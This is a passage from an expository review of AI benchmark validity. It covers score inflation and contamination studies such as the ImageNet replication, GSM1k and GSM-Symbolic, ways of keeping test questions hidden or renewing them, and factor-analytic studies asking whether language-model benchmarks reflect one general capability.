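The evidence is weaker for reading, where scores never recovered after the change and the old and new tests gave similar results for the median school in 1990. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that the study was a quasi-experiment in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The anonymity prevents anyone from checking the result, and one district can't show how common inflation is. But the study's conclusion about mathematics rests on more than one comparison, including one in which about 750 pupils took both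 the old and the new test in 1990. The median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on one and the 51st on the other.

### New photographs for old benchmarks

Developers who compare many versions of a model on one benchmark can end up with inflated scores even if the model never sees the answers. If twenty versions all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors, the best score on 198 questions will be about 94% by luck. By 2019, researchers had been developing image classifiers on the same photographs for almost ten years, and many people expected the published scores to be too high for this reason.

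In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this expectation by rebuilding the test sets of two benchmarks. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the website the original team had used, from about the same years, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture matched its label. They tested a decade's worth of models on 10,000 new photographs, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The margin of error from sampling that many photographs is at most about one point, so chance couldn't explain the fall. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

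The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was close to

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

with both figures in percent. A model ten points ahead on the old photographs was therefore about eleven points ahead on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues divide the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Here S is the old test set, S′ is the new one, and D and D′ are the populations of images they were drawn from. The first part measures how far developers have fitted their models to the old test set, the second measures how much harder one population is than the other, and the third is chance variation in the new sample. One model's results can't separate the first two parts, but results from many models can help. If developers had been fitting their models ever more closely to the old photographs,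 recent models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old, but they gained more. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in scores to harder photographs, though they admit that their comparison would have missed overfitting that lowered every model's score on the new photographs by the same amount.

Small changes in how the researchers selected photographs had a large effect on accuracy. They built three versions of the new test set from the same pool, all with correct labels, and varied only how many workers had to agree that a picture matched its label. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for one version and 2.1 points higher for another.

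Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why even the carefully matched version was too hard. Recht and colleagues had matched new photographs to old ones by the share of workers who accepted the label, but they estimated that share from only about ten workers per picture. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins from two piles, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair ones that landed heads each time, those look identical to the always-heads coins, though ten more flips would show the difference. In the same way, many of the new photographs had matched the old ones by luck and were actually less clear.

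Engstrom and colleagues asked forty workers about each picture. On average, the workers accepted 85.2% of the old labels and 80.7% of the new ones. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point fall unexplained, so most of the fall doesn't count as score inflation. But the fall does show that the original claim was narrow, because choosing correctly labelled photographs in a slightly different way was enough to lower a model's score by ten points.

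### Repeating a test of primary-school arithmetic

Language models brought a more direct problem, because they learn from text on the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are freely available. When benchmark items or answers appear in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for its effects on GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems. They had people write a parallel form called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and kept it private.

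Writers produced 2,108 problems for GSM1k. A second group solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded a problem if the answers differed. After further checks, they kept 1,205 problems that were similar to GSM8K's in the size of their answers and the number of steps needed. To test whether the two sets looked alike, the researchers showed people four problems from GSM8K and one from GSM1k and offered a reward for finding the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in fifteen minutes each, so the new problems were probably no harder.

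Some models nevertheless scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k. Almost every size and version of the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For a single model scoring near 90%, the difference between the two tests has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a two-point drop is weak evidence unless related models drop too. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both tests.

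Zhang and colleagues also found that even the models whose scores dropped most could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a contaminated score can be too high and still reflect some ability.

To test whether leaked questions explained the drops, the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the exact text of GSM8K's problems, since models tend to give a higher probability to text they saw in training. Models that gave the problems a higher probability also tended to drop further, but the relationship was loose. (Its exact strength is unclear because the paper reports 0.36 both as a correlation and as the square of one.) Scores can also be inflated without contamination. One of the models that dropped furthest gave the problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had used another model to score its reasoning step by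 step, which may have passed on the usual solutions without the questions. Other models did not drop even though their published training data confirmed that they had seen a few of the problems, so contamination does not always inflate scores.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used a less laborious method, changing the names and numbers in existing problems. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each, which gave 50 tests of 100 questions. The steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on the typical new version, often by more than one standard deviation. For GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, the difference was negligible.

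Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasize how widely scores varied between the 50 tests. The best and worst results were more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B and about 15 points apart for Phi-3.5-mini. But if a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each question, its best and worst results in 50 tests of 100 questions would typically be about 18 points apart. The variation shows that success on a problem depends partly on the numbers in it, but not that the models are unusually erratic.

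The better scores of 21 out of 25 models on the original questions are stronger evidence, but not as strong as that count suggests, because all 25 models took the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have convenient numbers, every model would benefit at once. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range and checked that the models could handle the arithmetic. However, they had no models that had certainly never seen GSM8K, which would have shown whether the new versions were harder.

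They also gave some problems an extra sentence that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%. They take this as a sign that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. But the altered problems are no longer a parallel form, because solving them also requires deciding what to ignore. The drop reveals a weakness that GSM8K doesn't test for, but it doesn't show that GSM8K scores are inflated.

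The newest models in both arithmetic studies date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the size of any score inflation today. By then, the best systems already scored above 95% on GSM8K. A model that can solve nearly every problem of this kind will do well on both old and new ones, whether or not the old ones leaked. GSM1k is also losing its value as a secret test, because Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it by June 2025.

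More recent work gives only indirect evidence. In the trial by Schroeder and colleagues, the best model got 98% of newly written school-science questions right, so high scores in 2026 are not confined to old, leaked material. But language models wrote those questions, and there were no older counterparts to compare them with, so the result can't show whether scores on established benchmarks are too high. The 22 models in NIST's study are newer than those in the arithmetic studies, but they answered existing questions. The 2024 pattern, in which weaker models scored lower on new questions and leading models didn't, may still hold for arithmetic. It would be risky to assume the same for graduate-level science or programming, where a model that has seen an answer is less likely to be able to work it out.

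### Telling the causes apart

A model can score lower on a second test because questions from the first test leaked, because it had practiced the first test's format, or because the new questions are harder. These causes should produce different results when researchers change something other than the questions.

| Cause | New questions, same format | Same content, new format | New questions for test-takers who never saw or practised for the old ones |
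|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Scores fall for models that had seen the old questions | Scores fall for the same models | No fall |
| Practice on the format | Little or no fall | Scores fall for those who practised | No fall |
| Harder new questions | Scores fall for almost everyone | Scores fall if the new test is harder | Scores fall |

The school study made the first two comparisons, and together its results point to practice as the explanation. GSM1k made the first and third. Its evidence that the new questions are no harder comes mainly from people, because the only suitable models were GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on text that predates GSM8K. These models could solve very few such problems, so their similar scores on the two sets are weak evidence that the sets are equally difficult. The study of new ImageNet photographs also made mostly the first comparison, and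 a second team measured how much harder the photographs were.

The best design avoids having to match new questions to old ones. Recht and colleagues point out that a benchmark's creators could write twice as many questions as they need, divide them at random, publish one half and hide the other for several years. Both halves would have the same writers, the same filter and, apart from chance, the same average difficulty. If a model later did much better on the published half, publication would have to be the cause. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden half for either of their image benchmarks, so they had to imitate the original process instead.

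Even a random split wouldn't detect practice on the format, because both halves use the same format. A developer who knows that buyers look at multiple-choice science scores may, without breaking any rule, train a model on thousands of other multiple-choice science questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task and argue in a 2024 paper that it distorts comparisons between models. A model that has had more of it may look more capable than one that would do equally well after the same preparation. They propose training every model further on the same relevant data before the test. If the gap between two models then disappears, it mostly reflected differences in preparation.

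Giving models equal practice is useful for comparing what they could learn to do, but a buyer may prefer the unadjusted score. If practice on science questions makes a model better at answering scientists' questions, adjusting for that practice would hide a real advantage. Testing the same content in a different format, such as open-ended questions, would show whether the practice improved anything besides the score.

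Developers can also search their training data for benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions and tasks from twelve groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K. It looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Searching for meaning improves on a simple text search, which would miss a paraphrased or translated question. But a developer can search only the data it has. If it started from another company's model, the benchmark questions may have been in that company's data. And since some of GSM8K's score inflation seems to have arisen without the questions themselves being in the training data, a search that finds no matches doesn't show that a score will hold up.

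### Hidden questions, new questions and rankings

Keeping the questions secret is the most obvious remedy for contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which tests models on datasets that developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers can contribute data and tasks, and developers can volunteer models for testing. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and are for models that process both images and text. NIST warns that with so few datasets, early results shouldn't be taken to predict performance in all real-world uses.

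If a company runs its model on its own computers, it receives the questions of a hidden test. With GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues trusted companies not to train on the questions they received, but also held back a few problems that no model had seen. Scores can leak information too. A developer who submits many versions and keeps the best is fitting the model to the test, even without seeing the questions. Such reuse can widen the margin of error considerably, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, so the test needs more questions. Limiting how often developers can submit a model, and how much detail they get back, would slow the leak.

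Keeping questions secret also stops outsiders from checking the answer key. Researchers found many of the errors in GSM8K and MMLU because anyone could read the questions. An organisation that hides its questions therefore needs its own independent reviewers, and it could publish old questions once it has replaced them.

Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, because a model can't have learned answers to questions that didn't exist when it was trained. Templates like those of GSM-Symbolic make new questions easy to produce. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers in old problems covers only a tiny part of the possible problems, and a model might learn the template. People can write more varied questions, but this costs more and gives less control over difficulty.

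Each new set also has to be comparable with the last. If this year's best model scores 84% and last year's scored 88% on an older set, the questions may have become harder. Exam boards, whose pupils change every year, face the same problem, but a downloaded model stays the same. AI evaluators can therefore give several such models every new set and treat a shared change in their scores as a change in difficulty. These reference models should be about as capable as the ones under test, since on ImageNet the weaker models lost more than the stronger ones when the photographs became harder. They also shouldn't have seen the earlier questions, or the new set will look harder than it is.

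A more modest approach is to keep the old questions and make claims only about rankings. The ImageNet result supports this, since models kept their order even though all their scores fell. But the order held because the cause of the fall affected every model in a similar way. Contamination and practice can affect some models much more than others. A model that dropped from 80% to 72% on new questions would fall behind one that dropped from 76% to 75%. Schools in the district that changed its test varied even more. In 1990, one school's median in mathematics was more than three years lower on the old test than on the new one, while five of the 36 schools did slightly better on the old test. A parent comparing schools by their published results could have been badly misled.

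Rankings are most reliable for models that are far apart in score and whose developers had similar opportunities to prepare. The order of models close together on a leaderboard often depends on the sample of questions, as NIST's comparison of benchmark and generalized accuracy shows. It may also depend on who submitted the model. Hardy and colleagues found that grouping leaderboard entries by contributor accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to ranking, more than grouping them by the models' internal design did. Part of this may reflect real differences in quality, since contributors train and document their models differently.

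A ranking doesn't show whether a model is good enough. A hospital that will accept one error in a hundred needs an estimate of the error rate, because the best of ten models may still make five. Someone has to test the chosen model on new questions from the hospital's own work, and on enough of them to measure a rare error. If the model makes no mistakes in 100 questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 questions without a mistake.

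## Correlation studies: do benchmarks reflect one general capability

A hospital can test a model on questions from its own work, but most people have only published benchmark scores. They want to know whether a model that leads on mathematics and law will also do well on a task nobody has tested. The scores would be better evidence of this if success on all the benchmarks came from one general capability. Researchers look for signs of such a capability by collecting many models' scores and checking whether the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others.

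The reasoning comes from psychology. If two tests both measure mathematical reasoning, test-takers who are above average on one should tend to be above average on the other. Psychologists call this convergent evidence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath to explain why it isn't enough by itself. If MATH scores correlated with FrontierMath scores no more closely than with scores on a geography quiz, the correlation wouldn't show that the two benchmarks measure anything specifically mathematical. They might only reflect how good a model is at benchmarks. Researchers therefore also need discriminant evidence, which consists of lower correlations with tests of other attributes. Desai and colleagues found that some benchmarks lacked this evidence.

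### From correlations to factors

A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations among several scores. In the simplest model, every test reflects one factor, g, plus something peculiar to that test:

xⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

Here xⱼ is a score on test j, and the loading λⱼ is how strongly that test reflects the factor. The remainder eⱼ includes chance and anything that only this test measures. If the scores and the factor all have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the remainders are unrelated to each other and to g, two tests correlate at the product of their loadings:

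rⱼₖ = λⱼλₖ

A mathematics test with a loading of 0.9 and a law test with a loading of 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.72. The factor accounts for 81% of the variance in the mathematics scores and 64% in the law scores.

Analysts start with the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. Suppose a history test correlates at 0.63 with mathematics and 0.56 with law. The square of the mathematics loading is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, or 0.81, which gives a loading of 0.9 again, and the history loading is 0.7. With only three tests, an analyst can nearly always find loadings that fit, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. A fourth test makes the model easier to refute. If a geography test's correlations with mathematics and law imply a loading of 0.6, it should correlate with history at 0.42. If the measured correlation is 0.70, history and geography share something that g doesn't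 explain, and the analyst would add a second factor.

With two or more factors, the same correlations fit more than one description. Suppose test A loads 0.8 on one factor and 0.4 on another, unrelated factor, and test B loads 0.4 and 0.8. They correlate at 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.64. They would also correlate at 0.64 if both loaded 0.85 on a general factor, and A loaded −0.28 and B loaded 0.28 on a second factor. The tests could therefore reflect two abilities, or one general ability and a relative strength in A or B. We can't tell from the scores which is right. Analysts choose the description that is easiest to interpret, a step they call rotation.

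Item response theory, one of the methods that Jo and Wilson compared, applies a similar idea to single questions. Its two-parameter version is often written as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

with ability θ and difficulty b on the same scale, and the discrimination a doing much the same job as a loading. A model with an ability of 1 has an 82% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, while a model with an ability of −1 has an 18% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.3, their chances would be 57% and 43%, and the answer would reveal little about either model. Some researchers, including Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply the discrimination by a constant of 1.702. On their scale the stronger model's chance would be 93%, so discriminations from different papers aren't directly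 comparable.

Because the formula accounts for difficulty, it can be used to compare models that answered different questions. But the difficulties are estimated from a particular group of models, and Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) warn in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* that all such estimates may change when the group changes. School testers can calibrate a question on thousands of pupils, whereas AI researchers often have only tens or hundreds of models, many of them related, and testing the same model again doesn't add another test-taker. Takayama and Shimizu also caution that "ability" in these formulas means performance on a given benchmark under a given procedure, not general intelligence.

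### Six studies of language models

Six studies differ on whether benchmarks reflect one general capability. Kearns reviews three of them, Burnell et al. (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ruan et al. (2024), and adds a fourth. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen et al., 2025) uses the widest range of tests, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses the newest models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors reported | Share of the largest |
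|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 or 34 | 0.56 | 3 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 2, one of them general | 66% of variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | not given | 3 components | about 80% of all variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | not given | 8 | not given |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 1 | 74.5% of shared variance, if three are extracted |

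Every available average correlation between tests is clearly positive, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates. They found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which they named "Artificial General Ability". A statistical model that sorted the tests into the groups psychologists use for human abilities didn't fit the data acceptably.

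Burnell and colleagues named their three factors language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The analysis used only 29 models, and its fit was well below the usual standards. Kearns and Zhu disagree about how many tasks it covered, so the table gives two numbers.

Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict scores rather than explain them, so they used principal components, which are weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the total variance as possible. That variance includes what is peculiar to single tests, whereas factor analysis tries to isolate what the tests share. Three components captured about 97% of the variance, and they used these to predict results on complex tasks outside the original seven tests. They fitted the predictions to weaker models and extrapolated to stronger ones. The results were more accurate than predictions based on the amount of computation used in training.

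Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks, with three wordings of each prompt, and reported eight skills. Two tasks from the same collection, one on recognising paraphrases and one on whether a sentence answers a question, were grouped under different skills, so tests with a shared origin or format don't necessarily measure the same thing. Results on other tasks predicted those on a film-review test almost completely, so that test adds little information, but the same was not true of GPQA.

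The names of the skills deserve less trust. Maimon and colleagues had language models name each factor from its highest-loading tasks. GPQA has a loading of 0.68 on the factor called graduate-level reasoning, but TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also has a loading of 0.42. No task loads above 0.38 on social and ethical judgement, so that factor is only weakly related to the tasks.

### Why one study finds eight factors and another finds one

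The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. Each candidate factor has an eigenvalue, the amount of variance it accounts for, on a scale where one test contributes 1. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those obtained from a same-sized table of random numbers.

The number of factors found in Zhu's twelve benchmarks depends on the method used to choose it. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total variance, and the next was 0.91. In random tables of the same size, the two largest eigenvalues would rarely exceed 1.79 and 1.57. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis therefore both keep one factor, but a third method, which gives credit for extra factors that improve the fit, keeps four.

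Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and also required the factors to account for 85% of the variance. A threshold of 1 is lenient, because with 60 models and 44 unrelated tests, chance alone would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 3. However, the factors stayed much the same when they removed 30% of the models at random. Keeping six or seven factors merged or lost some skills, and keeping nine or ten produced redundant factors. They present eight as a reasonable level of detail for these tasks, not as the only correct number.

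The correlation between two benchmarks depends on how much the sampled models differ in general capability. Suppose that each of two test scores is the sum of a general attribute with a variance of 1 and an independent part, specific to that test, with a variance of 0.25. The scores correlate at 1/1.25, or 0.80. If a researcher keeps only models that are more alike, so that the standard deviation of the general attribute halves, its variance falls to 0.25 and the correlation falls to 0.25/0.50, or 0.50, even though the tests are the same. A leaderboard that runs from small hobby models to the largest commercial ones will therefore tend to show a strong general factor, while a comparison of leading models from a single year may show a much weaker one.

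Near-duplicates also distort the results, because the quirks of a model with many versions are counted many times. Zhu's 96 entries include some models several times with different settings. Keeping one entry per model left 89 entries and raised the largest factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 90.2%. Since removing seven entries changed the share this much, it describes a particular table of scores and shouldn't be quoted as a fact about language models in general.

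### How much of the general factor is model size

Larger language models tend to be better at many tasks at once. In a thesis, Kearns suspected that earlier studies had mistaken size for a capability, and analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, such as tracking shuffled objects and recognising sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 parts. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

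Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model" with two changes. It allowed the number of parameters to influence the capabilities directly, and it transformed the scores to stretch differences near the top and bottom of the scale. On a test where guessing doesn't raise scores, a rise from 90% to 95% then counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. Instead of one dominant factor, the new model had three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory and had been a proxy for model size.

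The results don't support such a strong conclusion. Kearns also ran the analysis with the stretched scores but without model size, and the three largest factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%) as when model size was included. Changing the scale was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor. This result also fits a known weakness of ordinary factor analysis, which assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability even though they have to level off at 100%.

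A more direct check in the same thesis removes the part of each score that model size predicts and correlates what is left. The average correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a possible 19. Size explains some of the common pattern, but much of it remains among models of equal size. The rest could come from other advantages that improve all of a model's scores, such as better training data, because parameter count is only a rough measure of what goes into a model.

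### Zhu's tests of economic benchmarks

Parameter counts are mostly secret for the leading commercial models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that academic ones don't. The data were results as of 6 July 2026 from Artificial Analysis, which tests every model with the same software. The page listed 548 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons. Zhu kept the 421 that had enough scores, but the main results cover only the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

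Four of the twelve benchmarks are classed as economic. In GDPval, judges compare pairs of professional work samples. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of tasks in a computer's command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, the model must help a simulated customer while following a company's policy. The other eight benchmarks are academic and include GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and tests of scientific programming. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. This already suggested that the discriminant evidence was weak.

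| Claim | Threshold set in advance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | 74.5% | Met |
| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Met |
| Adjusting for date shrinks its share | At least 15 points | 14.9 points (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7) | Not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A retained factor with all four loadings at least 0.40 and above their other loadings | Only one factor retained | Not met |
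| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval above zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Error lower by 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Met with linear methods |

To adjust for date, Zhu removed the linear trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the factor analysis on the remainder. The largest factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the interval is wide enough to include both no drop and a drop of twice the threshold. When the analysis used one entry per model, the drop was 24.1 percentage points. Zhu had based the threshold partly on a reading of Kearns in which adjusting for model size cut the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%. Zhu later recognised that this reading was mistaken but did not change the threshold.

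In the structural test, the four economic benchmarks did not separate from the others after the date adjustment, since parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded mainly on the same one, at between 0.50 and 1.01. But AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, loaded on it at 0.69, higher than either of the customer-service benchmarks, so even in this exploratory analysis the factor is not clearly an economic one.

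In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and summarised each configuration's other eleven scores, either as a plain average or as scores on three factors. Using four-fifths of the configurations, Zhu estimated how the summary related to the hidden benchmark, then predicted the hidden scores of the remaining fifth. Zhu repeated this until every configuration had a prediction, and re-estimated the factors each time so that the hidden scores couldn't influence them.

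The advantage of using several factors depends on the prediction method. With ridge regression, a linear method that adds up weighted predictors and keeps the weights small, the plain average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. The squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where the hidden scores have a variance of 1. Predictions improved for all four benchmarks, although the margin of error for τ²-Bench included zero. With two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, the three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. Decision trees usually need more data than linear methods, so 96 configurations may have been too few for them.

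The structural and predictive results can both be right because the two analyses used different standards. In the structural analysis, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, and the best candidate reached only 0.91. A prediction can improve measurably with much less additional information than a factor needs to meet that threshold. Zhu concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should specify which kind of test it passed.

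The predictive result doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure something distinct. Using three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, by an average of 0.048, slightly more than for the economic ones. The information missing from an average score seems to be spread across the whole set. Similar benchmarks may also have helped, since Terminal-Bench Hard remained among the predictors when Terminal-Bench v2.1 was hidden. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test.

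Setting thresholds in advance makes these verdicts more credible, but the evidence that Zhu did so is modest. Zhu deposited the plan publicly only after the analysis, and the file records showing that it existed 59 minutes before data collection come from Zhu's own working environment.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Other researchers assume a single capability from the start, because that lets them compare models that never took the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which applies an item response curve to whole benchmarks:

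score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same curve as for single questions. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

An example with α set to 1 shows how the method links two models. Model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, which puts the hard benchmark two units above the easy one, with A halfway between them. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty and is one unit above A's capability. The method predicts that B would score 88% on the easy benchmark. Longer chains of shared benchmarks can connect models released years apart.

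Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and measured everything relative to it. The published index uses the same method with a different scale and newer data.

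The single scale is most useful for following progress over several years. Any one benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones, but the scale can continue as new benchmarks replace old ones. In data up to late 2025, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scale also corresponds well to the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate. Capability estimates from the scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

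But the index isn't evidence that a general capability exists, because the method would assign each model a single number even if its skills were unrelated. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and their prediction errors show why. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A company choosing a model for programming would miss useful information if it looked only at the index.

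The index also depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. If Epoch added ten programming benchmarks, models that are unusually good at programming would probably rise, because programming would count for more. Estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are the least certain, because few models have done well on them.

### A common cause or a common faculty

Newer phones tend to have better cameras, brighter screens and longer-lasting batteries. A factor analysis of phone reviews from the past ten years would show a strong general factor, and a phone's camera score would help predict its battery life. The camera, screen and battery are separate parts, but their quality is correlated because manufacturers improve all of them every year and spend more on them in expensive models.

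Language models could show the same pattern. Suppose that more training text improves a model's law answers by adding facts, and its arithmetic through entirely separate circuits. Law and arithmetic scores would then rise together across many models, even though the two skills shared nothing within each model. Zhu accepts that the strong correlations fit equally well with one underlying capability or with several that improve together over time. A factor of this kind describes differences between models. It may have a real cause, such as the amount spent on training, without being an ability that any one model uses to answer questions.

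If one faculty produced both a model's arithmetic and its legal skills, improving the model's arithmetic through that faculty should also improve its law answers, and damaging the faculty should harm both. If the skills only share a history, a developer could improve one without changing the other. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by training a single model further on arithmetic alone and retesting it on law. Correlations across thousands of models can't replace such an experiment. Kearns also recognises this and doesn't interpret the thesis's factors as causes.

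Comparing models of the same size or age is a weaker check, but existing data allow it. Correlations remained after Kearns adjusted for size, and a dominant factor remained after Zhu adjusted for date, which is evidence that neither variable alone explains everything. These results don't establish a shared faculty, because a well-funded developer's model may be better at many separate skills than other models of the same size and date.

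Researchers can also look for generality within a single system. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo call a system general if it succeeds at nearly all easy problems and fails mainly at hard ones. An ordinary pocket calculator is general in this sense, even though it fails on numbers too long for its display, but a calculator that multiplies only even numbers isn't very general. A model that solves hard algebra but fails at easy geometry would be less general than one with the same average score that fails only on hard problems. This measure describes the pattern of one model's successes but doesn't show what produces it, and it still needs difficulty estimates from a group of models.

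### The reply from prediction

People who use general scores can reply that the scores don't need to measure a general faculty to be useful. A buyer wants to know how a model will do on tests that nobody has run, and general scores can help predict that. In Zhu's study, for example, a plain average of eleven benchmarks explained most of the variation in scores on a twelfth that was left out of the average.

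Such predictions also reflect more than model size. Kearns hid each of the 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard in turn, estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden part to learn how to predict the top 20%. Predictions from size alone had the largest error on all 19 parts. Their average squared error was 3.56, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 1.16 for Kearns's structured model. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, so the thesis gives no firm reason to prefer either way of summarising the scores.

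In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) analysed individual answers from 172 language models to more than 217,000 questions from 22 datasets. They hid a fifth of the answers and predicted whether each was right, using an item response model that gave each language model a single ability across all datasets. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the item response model gave the right one a higher probability of being right about 83% of the time. Giving each language model a separate ability for each dataset raised this only to 87%.

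The small difference is weaker evidence than it seems that a single ability is sufficient, because much of the success comes from knowing which questions are hard. Truong and colleagues point this out, having found that question difficulty contributed more to the predictions than differences between models did. The hidden answers were also chosen at random, so the analysis usually included the same model's answers to other questions from the same dataset. Predicting a model's answers on an entirely new kind of test would be harder.

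Prediction may not require a complicated factor analysis, either. In Zhu's data, the largest of the three factors alone explained only 11% of the variation in hidden economic scores, far less than the plain average did. Maimon and colleagues compared the scores of 13 of the models they studied with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. The models' average across eight skills correlated with the ratings at 0.73, and the plain average of all their task scores correlated at about 0.86.

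Predicting scores well across a wide range of models doesn't help much in choosing between two leading ones. In Zhu's study, predictions from the plain average had a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If scores on the hidden benchmark had a standard deviation of ten points, predictions would typically be off by almost five, more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Anyone choosing between such models would need their actual scores on that benchmark.

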